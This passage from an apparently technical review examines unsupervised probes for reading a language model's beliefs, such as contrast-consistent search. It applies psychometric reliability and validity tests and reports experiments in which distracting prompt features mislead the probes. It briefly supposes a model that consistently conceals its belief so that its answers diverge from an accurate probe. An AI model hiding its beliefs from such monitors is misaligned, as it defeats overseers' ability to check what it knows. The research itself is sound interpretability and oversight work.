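Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with simple statements about science and companies. They paired each sentence with its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". At three late layers, linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, compared with 0.2 for a probe that ignores the activations. Their accuracy was only 53% to 56%, and choosing the better sign guarantees at least 50%. Overfitting may explain the low loss, since the probes had thousands of weights and only hundreds of pairs to train on.

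Levinstein and Herrmann also trained small neural networks as probes. At two of the three layers, the probes learned to detect which sentence in each pair contained the negation. Mean subtraction had not completely removed the difference between negated and unnegated sentences. A negation detector is perfectly consistent because exactly one sentence in each pair contains "not".

Roger (2023) reports the opposite failure in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He retested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only data sets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. On questions outside the training set, the loss, which penalises inconsistency and low confidence, was sometimes higher than the 0.2 that a constant guess of 0.4 would give. The probes often classified both answers to a question as true, or both as false. Their final classifications were still mostly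 right because they tended to give the right answer a slightly higher probability. For example, a probe that gives "Yes" 0.99 and "No" 0.90 has a loss of 0.89² + 0.90², or about 1.6, but its averaged estimate is 0.545, so its answer is "Yes".

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, give an example of both failures in the same model. They applied CCS to UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder, using yes-no questions about short passages. The encoder probe gave confident probabilities but was right 52.3% of the time. The decoder probe's probabilities clustered around 0.5, but its accuracy was 97.8%. Fry and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop interpreting CCS outputs as probabilities.

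CCS can answer accurately even when its probabilities are inconsistent, because it uses consistency only to choose a direction. It then answers "Yes" whenever the "Yes" text scores higher than the "No" text along that direction. Scores of 3 and 2 become probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88, which are badly inconsistent because they should add up to one. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.62 and 0.38, which do add up to one. The "Yes" text scores 1 higher in both cases, so CCS answers "Yes" both times.

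Burns replied to Roger that accuracy matters more than loss. Burns also thinks the distinction between training and test questions matters less for a method without labels, since researchers can always train on the questions they care about. Both points are reasonable if the aim is to sort statements into useful groups, but they weaken the argument that consistency singles out belief. Nobody can check accuracy on questions that people can't answer, so the loss would be the only evidence, and a low loss on training questions is easy to get. Roger recommends more data or a stronger penalty on large weights to make the probes' consistency carry over to new questions.

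### How much the consistency loss contributes

CCS's accuracy might come mostly from the contrast pairs, since simpler searches on the same pairs did almost as well in the original study. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation that the top principal component achieved 97% of CCS's accuracy and bimodal salience search 98%. Guessing would achieve about 70%, so these percentages make the methods look slightly closer than they are. But Farquhar and colleagues found that principal components and k-means generally did at least as well as CCS on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

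Principal components partly reflect consistency. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of the two texts in a pair, after mean subtraction. The method finds a direction with a large average (a − b)², which equals a² + b² − 2ab. The squares are large when the scores are extreme, which resembles confidence, and −2ab is large when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Emmons credits this explanation to Nora Belrose. But the resemblance is loose. Scores of 3 and −2 give the same (a − b)² as scores of 5 and 0, which is 25, although the second pair is much less consistent.

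Fry and colleagues built a training objective in which researchers can set how much consistency counts. In the same notation, it minimises the average of

(λ − 1)(a − b)² + λ(a + b)²

along directions of fixed length. With λ = 0, only the separation between the two texts matters. As λ rises, the objective increasingly penalises pairs whose scores don't cancel out. At λ = 1/2 it equals 2ab, the quantity that Schouten and Bloem minimise in their method without random starts.

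They tried several objectives on five data sets with activations from DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA. The table shows some of the averages. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. CCS scores below 1 because different random starts lead to different directions.

| Training objective | Accuracy | Similarity to CCS directions |
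|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| Adjustable objective, λ set to resemble CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| Adjustable objective, λ set for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| Top principal component | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Labelled probe | 86.7% | 0.36 |

Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, so the 75.6% result is not fully label-free. No method was best on every model. CCS beat the top principal component on UnifiedQA's decoder, by 83% to 75%, but lost to it on DeBERTa, by 77% to 86%. Still, a method that rewards consistency only loosely did as well as CCS on average, with directions about 80 degrees away from those of CCS. If consistency were what made CCS work, we would not expect this. Fry and colleagues attribute the success of CCS to the contrast pairs.

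The pairs contain a good deal of information even without labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a search that takes the top principal component of the differences between true and false statements. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" within any pair would not change the result, because reversing a difference doesn't affect how far it extends along any line. The search therefore uses only the fact that the two statements differ in truth value. But whoever writes a pair must know which statement is true, so the paper does not call the method as a whole unsupervised. CCS has an advantage here because anyone can write "Yes" and "No" after a question without knowing the answer.

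### Whether more coherence would help

We could require a direction to be consistent under "and", "or" and chains of inference, as well as under negation. This would exclude many irrelevant features, including whether the text opens with the word "Are". Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that even requiring consistency with all the laws of probability would isolate truth, since other properties can be just as coherent.

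Newer methods tend to give logic a smaller role. Internal coherence maximisation, the algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, selects labels mainly by how well the model can predict them from one another. Giving every statement the same label would score well by that standard, so the algorithm excludes such trivial solutions using simple logical rules, for example that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right.

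*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends such methods on theoretical grounds. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, so a set of answers is coherent if the model assigns high probability to the whole set. Preferring coherent sets then works like preferring simple explanations, which keeps a method from fitting chance patterns in a small number of labelled examples. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available standard for this purpose because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

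This notion of coherence is much more demanding than that of CCS. It gives a reason to expect accurate answers, but not the same reason to expect answers that match the model's beliefs. A model trained on human text may also assign high probability to a set of answers because many people would give them together, even if they include common misconceptions.

### How many truth-like features there are

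Burns had anticipated part of the problem in 2022, arguing that a model probably represents only a few truth-like features. Keeping track of what is true and what people would say is true would be more useful to a model than working out what Bill Gates thinks of every sentence, unless the prompt calls for it. Burns guessed that one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, would identify the model's beliefs. Researchers could find one feature, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had found them all.

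Burns suggested distinguishing a feature for human opinion from one for the model's own belief by using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On these questions, scores from the human-opinion feature should be about 0.5, and scores from the belief feature should be close to 0 or 1. CCS is poorly suited to this test because its confidence loss rewards extreme scores.

Roger ran a version of the repeated search, following an idea of Belrose's. Each run of CCS had to find a direction at right angles to all earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 runs, especially on UnifiedQA. For one probe trained on all the data sets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these directions often work well too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and choosing one takes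 20 bits instead of three.

Burns answered that the 20 directions may all sort statements the same way, in which case they would count as one feature for practical purposes. Roger gives an example in which every true statement has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each activation alone then separates true from false perfectly, and the directions are at right angles to one another, although the model has encoded only one distinction.

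Another of Roger's experiments seemed to support Burns. Roger used labels to compute the average activations of true and of false statements, then removed the direction between the two averages. Both CCS and labelled training then did no better than guessing, which Burns took as a sign that there is really just one truth-like feature. In the example with activations of 1 and −1, the direction between the averages is (1, 1, …, 1), and removing it moves every statement to zero. Removing only the first activation would leave the others intact, which is why CCS could keep finding new directions.

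Commenters on Roger's post pointed out that the result may be due more to linear algebra than to anything specific to language models. Removing the direction connecting the two groups' averages makes those averages identical, and a linear probe usually can't separate groups with the same average. One commenter constructed data with two independent dimensions that each predicted the label, and linear classification failed there too after the removal. If a model represented truth along one dimension and popular opinion along another, and the two agreed on the test questions, the connecting direction would mix both, and removing it would make linear probes fail in the same way. The number of features therefore can't be inferred from the 20 directions or their joint removal.

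It would be more informative to compare the 20 probes' outputs on questions where truth, popular opinion and the model's belief might differ. Roger's questions are not of this kind. Two probes that are each 92% accurate must agree on at least 84% of questions, whatever they measure.

Farquhar and colleagues reject the assumption that language models have few truth-like features. Models can represent a great many features, and representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions, helps them predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own, so further logical requirements would not exclude them.

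This argument is plausible, but it does not show how many of these features are active when a model reads a plain question that mentions nobody's views. Burns's claim concerns only the features that a model represents consistently, and no experiment has counted them. Even a small number would not show that consistency singles out belief. Burns suspected in 2022 that the models of the time might represent only what a person would say is true. If so, there would be a single truth-like feature, and CCS could find it every time without finding the model's belief.

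## Reliability and agreement between methods

Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives about the same scores when they repeat it or use an equivalent version. By this standard, a search that finds the same feature every time is reliable, whatever the feature is. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by very similar methods, and treat agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity.

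### Running the search again

The simplest way to check a questionnaire's reliability is to give it to the same people twice. Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* that the psychologist Truman Kelley advised against this in 1923, partly because people remember their answers. A language model doesn't remember earlier answers, but the same text gives the same activations every time, so researchers instead repeat the search for a direction with new random starting weights.

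In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger ran CCS ten times on each data set and measured the cosine of the angle between the resulting directions. Where CCS was accurate, it found roughly the same direction each time. Roger counts even a cosine of 0.4 (an angle of 66 degrees) as high, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. In UnifiedQA, which has 1,024 activations per token, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.03.

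The angle between two probe directions doesn't determine how closely the probes' scores correlate. Suppose three statements have the activations (3, 0), (1, 0) and (−2, 0). Their scores are 3, 1 and −2 along the direction (1, 0), and 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8 along (0.4, 0.92). The cosine between the directions is about 0.4, but the scores correlate perfectly because these activations vary only along the first axis. A reliability study should therefore compare scores for individual statements as well as angles.

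Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 random starts in each experiment, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on Chinchilla, the prompts described a character who deliberately misclassifies texts about companies, and almost half of the CCS probes predicted the character's answers for those texts instead of the correct ones. Two runs chosen at random would therefore disagree on most of the company texts about half the time. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss would hide this split and would not show which group of probes had found the model's belief.

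Principal components and k-means varied less between runs on Chinchilla. This makes them more reliable but not necessarily more valid, since a method that always picks the most prominent feature will give repeatable results even if that feature is unrelated to belief.

### What an untrained probe can do

Roger also tested untrained probes with random weights, which were 75% accurate on average on some easy data sets. This can happen if the difference between true and false texts dominates the activations after mean subtraction. Most directions are then at least slightly aligned with that difference and separate many true texts from false ones. About half of these directions point the wrong way, but choosing the sign with test labels turns an accuracy of 25% into 75%.

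Burns replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes do so well on most models and data sets. Both points are fair, but a trained probe's accuracy is less impressive when an untrained one reaches 75%. Roger recommends comparing new methods with random probes instead of with 50% accuracy, and Farquhar and colleagues adopted this baseline. The accuracy of random probes also matters for reliability, because two probes that are each 75% accurate and make independent errors would agree on 62.5% of questions (0.75² + 0.25²), even if neither had learned anything.

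### Changing the words

Psychologists write two versions of a test, called parallel forms, so that people don't answer the second time from memory. Kelley wanted each question in one version to match a question in the other in type and difficulty, without being nearly identical to it. For language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using prompts with the same meaning but different wording, to check whether a test measures the construct or just the prompts' phrasing.

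Roger made a small change to the input by adding words after the answer. On UnifiedQA, this did not affect the accuracy of CCS. On GPT-J, adding a full stop made no difference either, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. Probes trained with labels still worked well on that layer, so its activations still contained the information needed to classify the answers. CCS was more accurate on activations from eight layers earlier. Roger suggests that GPT-J's last layer retains mainly information useful for predicting the next word, and the next word may depend less on the answer's truth once other words follow the answer.

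Farquhar and colleagues compared three reasonable prompts for TruthfulQA. The default prompt gives a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt adds an instruction to interpret each question literally and not to fall for common myths. The "professor" prompt says that a Professor Smith was given these same instructions. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for principal components and k-means. On T5-11B, most results were close to chance with all three prompts. The differences were less systematic on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, though k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt.

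Farquhar and colleagues argue that if these methods detected knowledge, an instruction to take questions literally shouldn't matter. However, the prompts may not be parallel forms in Kelley's sense. Lin and colleagues found that the professor prompt improves models' own answers, so it may change how a model evaluates a claim as well as how accurately a probe detects the result. The experiment is stronger evidence that, in practice, researchers have no principled way to choose a prompt without labels.

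Labelled probes can be just as sensitive to wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted a labelled "honesty direction" to activations on TruthfulQA questions. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original form, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as restructuring the sentences or translating them into another language and back. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking the model to judge correctness could make labelled probes for factual statements almost perpendicular to those fitted without the instruction.

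A model's own answers are also an unstable standard for comparison. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but for some models and benchmarks more than 23% of answers switched between right and wrong.

### Averaging over wordings

Psychologists often estimate reliability from a single sitting by checking whether the parts of a test agree, a property called internal consistency. The oldest method correlates people's scores on one half of the test with their scores on the other half, but the result depends on how the test is split. In 1937, Kuder and Richardson therefore derived a single estimate from all the items. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure today, extends their formula.

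In a study of belief, several wordings of one claim could serve as the items. If the scores for any two wordings correlate at r across claims, the average over k wordings has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If a probe's scores on different wordings of a claim have an average correlation of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of the average over four wordings at 2/2.5 = 0.8. Averaging is an easy way to reduce the random effects of wording, but it doesn't reduce effects that all the wordings share. If every version of a claim sounds familiar and the probe responds to familiarity, the average will measure familiarity more reliably than any single score does.

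### How unreliability weakens a correlation

An unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything, even the construct it is supposed to measure. Suppose a probe's scores for a set of statements have a variance of 10, with 8 from stable differences between statements and 2 from random error. The probe's reliability is 0.8. A second measure, such as the bets the model makes on the same statements, also has a variance of 10, with 7 from stable differences and 3 from random error, so its reliability is 0.7. If the covariance of the two measures is 6, their correlation is 6/√(10 × 10) = 0.60.

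Random errors increase the variances but leave the covariance unchanged, because they are unrelated to each other and to everything else. Without them, the correlation would be 6/√(8 × 7), or about 0.80. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to calculate this from the observed correlation and the two reliabilities, a procedure called the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = 0.60 / √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.80

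Even if both measures captured exactly the same thing, we would expect their observed correlation to be at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Someone who expected a perfect belief probe to correlate at nearly 1 with the model's bets would therefore judge this probe too harshly.

Traub describes how Spearman used the correction to challenge the statistician Karl Pearson's finding that brothers' mental abilities correlated at about 0.5. Spearman's corrected figure was 0.8. Pearson called the formula "clearly wrong" because it sometimes gives correlations above one. Spearman blamed those values on sampling error.

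For probes, the more serious concern is that the correction assumes independent errors. Suppose that odd wording pushes both measures in the same direction for some statements, adding 2 to their covariance. The observed correlation rises to 0.80 and the corrected one to 1.07, which is impossible for a correlation. Two probes that read the same activations are especially likely to share errors. Even when the errors are independent, the correction doesn't improve the measures. Schumacker explains in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction helps to tell whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two measures are unrelated.

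### When CCS and principal components agree

Agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct is evidence of what psychologists call convergent validity. Agreement between CCS and principal components seems to be such evidence, since only CCS explicitly requires consistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that, in every case, the two methods classified questions the same way more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

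Two methods may agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict simply because some questions are harder than others, so such agreement does not show that they track the same feature, let alone belief. If two classifiers are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of yes-no questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. If both are instead always right on the easy half of the questions and 60% accurate on the hard half, with independent errors there, each is still 80% accurate overall. But they now agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones (0.6² + 0.4²), or 76% overall.

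CCS and principal components also have a lot in common. Researchers apply them to the same contrast pairs, take activations from the same layer and token, subtract the same averages, and use the same labels to choose each probe's sign. If the main difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts is something other than belief, both methods can find it, as they did when Farquhar and colleagues inserted distracting features into the prompts. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between the two methods is closer to reliability than to validity. Farquhar and colleagues see it as a further sign that the consistency requirement contributes little, not as evidence of belief. They suggest that future label-free methods may behave similarly even if they rest on different principles.

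Less similar methods can disagree. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared methods for identifying which language a multilingual model uses internally. One method probed the activations for language structure, and others decoded intermediate activations into words. The decoding methods showed a stronger bias towards English, and the activation probe identified the language at earlier layers. A researcher who compared only decoding methods might have concluded that these models work internally in English.

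### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Scores can agree because they reflect the same construct or because they come from the same method. Campbell and Fiske cite ratings of teachers that the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined in 1920. Ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of voice quality. Thorndike found this unreasonably high and suspected a "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of a teacher affects every rating. Campbell and Fiske use the term "method variance" for variation in scores that comes from how a construct is measured. To separate this variation from variation in the construct itself, they measure several constructs by several methods and arrange all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

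For a belief probe, the constructs might be the model's belief in a statement (b), the statement's likelihood as text (t) and the opinion of Alice, a character described in the prompt (o). Researchers could measure each of them in three ways for several hundred statements:

- Label-free probe (P): they fit a CCS probe to "Yes" and "No" answers to "Is this true?", "Do people often write this?" or "Would Alice agree?"
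- Direct answer (A): the model answers the same question with a number from 0 to 100.
- Choice (C): the model decides how many points to stake on the statement being true, on its appearing on a random web page, or on Alice agreeing with it.

All the numbers in this table are invented. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different measures of the same construct are in bold.

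| | Pb | Pt | Po | Ab | At | Ao | Cb | Ct | Co |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pb: probe, belief | (0.85) | | | | | | | | |
| Pt: probe, likelihood | 0.66 | (0.80) | | | | | | | |
| Po: probe, Alice's opinion | 0.33 | 0.31 | (0.80) | | | | | | |
| Ab: answer, belief | **0.43** | 0.22 | 0.11 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| At: answer, likelihood | 0.50 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.31 | (0.70) | | | | |
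| Ao: answer, Alice's opinion | 0.19 | 0.17 | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.26 | (0.80) | | | |
| Cb: choice, belief | **0.43** | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.64** | 0.22 | 0.13 | (0.75) | | |
| Ct: choice, likelihood | 0.50 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.22 | **0.49** | 0.17 | 0.31 | (0.70) | |
| Co: choice, Alice's opinion | 0.17 | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.11 | 0.15 | **0.56** | 0.20 | 0.24 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading such a matrix. Here is how the belief probe does on each:

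1. Different measures of the same construct should correlate substantially. The belief probe correlates at 0.43 with both the direct answers and the choices about belief, so it passes.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither construct nor method. The belief probe fails, because it correlates at 0.50 with the model's direct answers about likelihood.
3. They should also be higher than correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. The belief probe fails again, because it correlates at 0.66 with the likelihood probe.
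4. The constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. In the direct answers and the choices, belief is only slightly more closely related to likelihood than to Alice's opinion. In the probe scores, the correlation with likelihood is twice as high, so the pattern differs.

A researcher who had measured only belief might have called the probe promising based on the two correlations of 0.43. Low reliability doesn't explain the failure, since correcting for attenuation raises 0.43 to 0.52 but also raises 0.50 to 0.65, which remains larger. The invented numbers come from a rule under which the belief probe responds twice as strongly to likelihood as to belief. The probe for Alice's opinion meets the first three criteria, so in this example label-free probing works in general but found the wrong direction for belief.

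Even a good matrix would have one of the limitations of Smolin and Wilder's method. If a model consistently concealed its belief, its direct answers and choices could agree with each other but not with an accurate probe.

Psychological tests often did badly by these criteria. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that had measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in children through peer ratings and a word-association test. Different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 within the peer ratings, while the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 between the two methods. The peer ratings were quite reliable, at 0.74 to 0.89, so checking their reliability alone would not have exposed the problem. The matrix is still used, and Marsh et al. extend it with latent correlations, which estimate how constructs relate once measurement error is removed.

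### Benchmarks and questionnaires for AI

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the matrix to 56 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and checked how similarly each pair ranked the models. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because scores barely differed between models and four because results depended heavily on how models formatted their answers.

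Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal correlate. A shared score format had a larger coefficient (0.275) than a shared concept (0.138). When they distinguished only between free answers graded by a language model and all other formats, the positive effect of a shared concept disappeared.

Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias, fails in the same way as the invented belief probe. One of its questions describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons poorly, and BBQ accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Desai and colleagues caution that their benchmarks do not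 combine every concept with every format, as a full matrix would, and that general ability may cause many of the correlations.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' self-reports with their behavior. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questions about its own tendencies, such as refusing harmless requests, 30 times each. The answers formed five traits with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Language models rated all of them for the same traits, and 151 people rated a subset.

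Human ratings correlated with the language models' ratings at 0.51 on average, but with the self-descriptions at only 0.09. Unreliable ratings explain little of this gap, because the human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Self-descriptions and human ratings correlated noticeably only for wordiness, at 0.40, and even that estimate is uncertain because it is based on 25 models. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably.

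These results count against the common view, stated in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), that high internal consistency (alpha) across different prompts shows that a test reliably captures a model's latent traits. Contreras's questionnaire had a high alpha but captured hardly anything that people could see in the models' behaviour. Even two kinds of self-description, rating agreement with statements and choosing responses to scenarios, ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

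Contreras also found possible shared method variance. For responsiveness, a trait that includes adapting to the user, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. Perhaps language models have learned similar associations about helpful assistants, which affect both their self-descriptions and their ratings of others. The difference between the two correlations barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Researchers who use one language model to check a probe on another should still consider shared method variance.

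### Four confidence signals in one conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared a probe with three other signals of a model's confidence in the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and a simulated user then sent a follow-up message. Tran measured the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of the words in its answer, and P(True), the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Tran fitted the probe on labelled data to predict whether the first answer was correct, then froze it. The table shows how the signals changed when the user asked the model to answer again or insisted on a wrong answer, and how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones.

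| Signal | Mean change after re-asking | Mean change after a wrong suggestion | AUROC, first answer | AUROC after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Likelihood of the answer | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Frozen labelled probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | +0.007 | −0.258 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Likelihood, the probe and P(True) all have an AUROC of about 0.85 on the first answers, but a single message from the user affects them differently. After the user makes a wrong suggestion, P(True) still distinguishes right from wrong answers, while the probe and likelihood become much worse at it. Re-asking the question provides no new evidence and corrects none of the model's wrong answers, yet stated confidence falls while likelihood and the probe score rise.

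On the 81 answers that stayed wrong after re-asking, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average, while P(True) hardly changed. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Tran concludes that on this model the probe follows whichever answer the model is keeping, whether or not it is true. On questions held out from training, the score still rose by 0.32 for answers that stayed wrong. The result also held on Llama-3-8B, but not on four other models, so it may not apply to labelled probes in general.

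Tran argues that signals which respond to different messages and disagree about the same conversation "cannot both estimate a single latent conversational confidence". Such signals can't be interchangeable, but each could still reflect a common belief along with something else, such as the length of the conversation for one and the fluency of the answer for another. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number accounted well for a model's stated probabilities and its decisions, though they studied one-off questions without a user pushing back. Tran's four signals are four methods for measuring one intended construct. To find out how much the signals reflect a common belief, researchers would have to use the same four methods on a second construct, such as the model's commitment to its last answer.

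## Telling belief apart from rival features

Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not simply follow a construct other than the intended one. A multitrait-multimethod matrix looks for such evidence in correlations. Researchers can also test for it directly by changing one property of a text, leaving the others alone, and checking whether the probe's score moves. For a belief probe, the main rivals are:

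| Rival feature | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| An incidental word | The answer appears together with a particular unrelated word. |
| A character's opinion | The answer agrees with someone in the prompt. |
| A sentiment match | Two words, such as "positive" and "positive", are the same. |
| Likelihood | The text is probable in its context. |
| Common acceptance | Most people would agree with the claim. |
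| The answer the task calls for | The instructions or rewards favour this answer, whether or not it is true. |

A good belief probe may correlate with some of these, but when belief and a rival disagree, the score should follow belief.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether label-free searches would pick up features they had planted in the prompts. They used Chinchilla and two versions of the smaller model T5, with 50 random starts for each kind of probe. In the first experiment, each text quoted a film review and stated that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the contrast pairs and "Shed" to the end of the rest.

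CCS, principal components and k-means all classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without these words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to about 50%, which is chance. Principal components and k-means instead sorted the texts by their last word. Many CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy, but others trained from different random starts did not.

The experiment resembles a control task, a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed for labelled probes in 2019. In a control task, researchers give words arbitrary labels and train a probe to predict them. If a probe is 95% accurate on the real labels and 90% accurate on the arbitrary ones, its accuracy may mostly reflect its ability to memorise. But a control task can't show which meaningful feature a probe has found. The "Banana" and "Shed" experiment exposes a different weakness, because the probes found an arbitrary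 division of the texts that nobody had trained them to predict.

Prompts in real data sets rarely end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next tested the methods with an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern, but it was as clear as on Chinchilla only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

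The probes may have detected whether two words match, rather than an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a probe could get the same results this way. If Alice thinks a review is "positive", that word appears twice in the text that ends in "positive" but only once in the text that ends in "negative". Both explanations predict the same result for every text in the experiment. A prompt such as "Alice disagrees with Bob, who thinks it is positive" would separate them, because Alice's opinion would be the opposite of the word in the prompt.

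Alice's opinion can also be evidence about the review rather than just a distraction. If a trusted expert calls an ambiguous review positive, a sensible reader should become more confident that it is positive, and a belief probe's score should rise too. This doesn't justify a probe score that ignores the review entirely, but it makes the experiment a less clean test than the one with random words. Telling the model that Alice answers by tossing a coin would remove this problem.

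The task in the third experiment was to choose the topic of a short text, and half of the texts were about companies. Alice never stated an opinion about the text in question. Instead, the prompt gave examples in which she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and explained that she did this because she dislikes capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other topics, so that wrong answers about companies would not reverse the sign. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they did well on everything else. Principal components and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

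These CCS probes may have correctly tracked whether the whole prompt was true. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment with a prompt that ends in "Alice says" and one of the two choices. If Alice always misclassifies companies, the sentence reporting her wrong answer is true. A probe that tracked the truth of the whole sentence would therefore agree with Alice about companies, while one that tracked only the correct topic would not.

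Laurito and colleagues did not find the effect in three smaller models, and they suspect that model size explains the difference. Their results include some of the better evidence for label-free probes. When the prompt described Alice's bias, the accuracy of Mistral-7B's own answers on companies fell from 96% to 39%, but the top principal component remained 100% accurate. In this case, at least, the probe was not just detecting the answer the model was most likely to give.

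Canavan and colleagues used distractions that are more likely to occur in practice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems with two proposed solutions, and added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the solution's tense usually lowered it by less than two. Features that are more prominent to the model seem to reduce the probes' accuracy more.

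In another test, Canavan and colleagues used political statements from a fact-checking website, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. The task was to judge whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method that had no labels for this task sorted the statements more by whether they were left-wing than by whether they were correct. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal components. Without labels to check against, researchers might not notice such a failure until it caused harm.

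### What cluster normalisation removes

It may seem odd that "Banana" can mislead these searches, since both texts in a pair end in it and the searches look for differences between the two. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may represent combinations of features. Here is an invented example in which the first activation depends on the combination of the answer word and the last word, and the second depends on whether the text is true:

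| Review | Last word | Activations of the "positive" text | After subtracting the overall average | After subtracting the average for that last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | Banana | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| unfavourable | Banana | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| favourable | Shed | (−3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| unfavourable | Shed | (−3, −1) | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |

The "negative" text for each review has the opposite activations, such as (−3, −1) in the first row. Both activations are therefore perfectly consistent, and the first varies more. The usual mean subtraction doesn't help because the "positive" texts already average (0, 0). If researchers treat the "Banana" and "Shed" texts separately, the average "positive" text is (3, 0) in one group and (−3, 0) in the other. Subtracting these averages removes the effect of the word and leaves the effect of truth.

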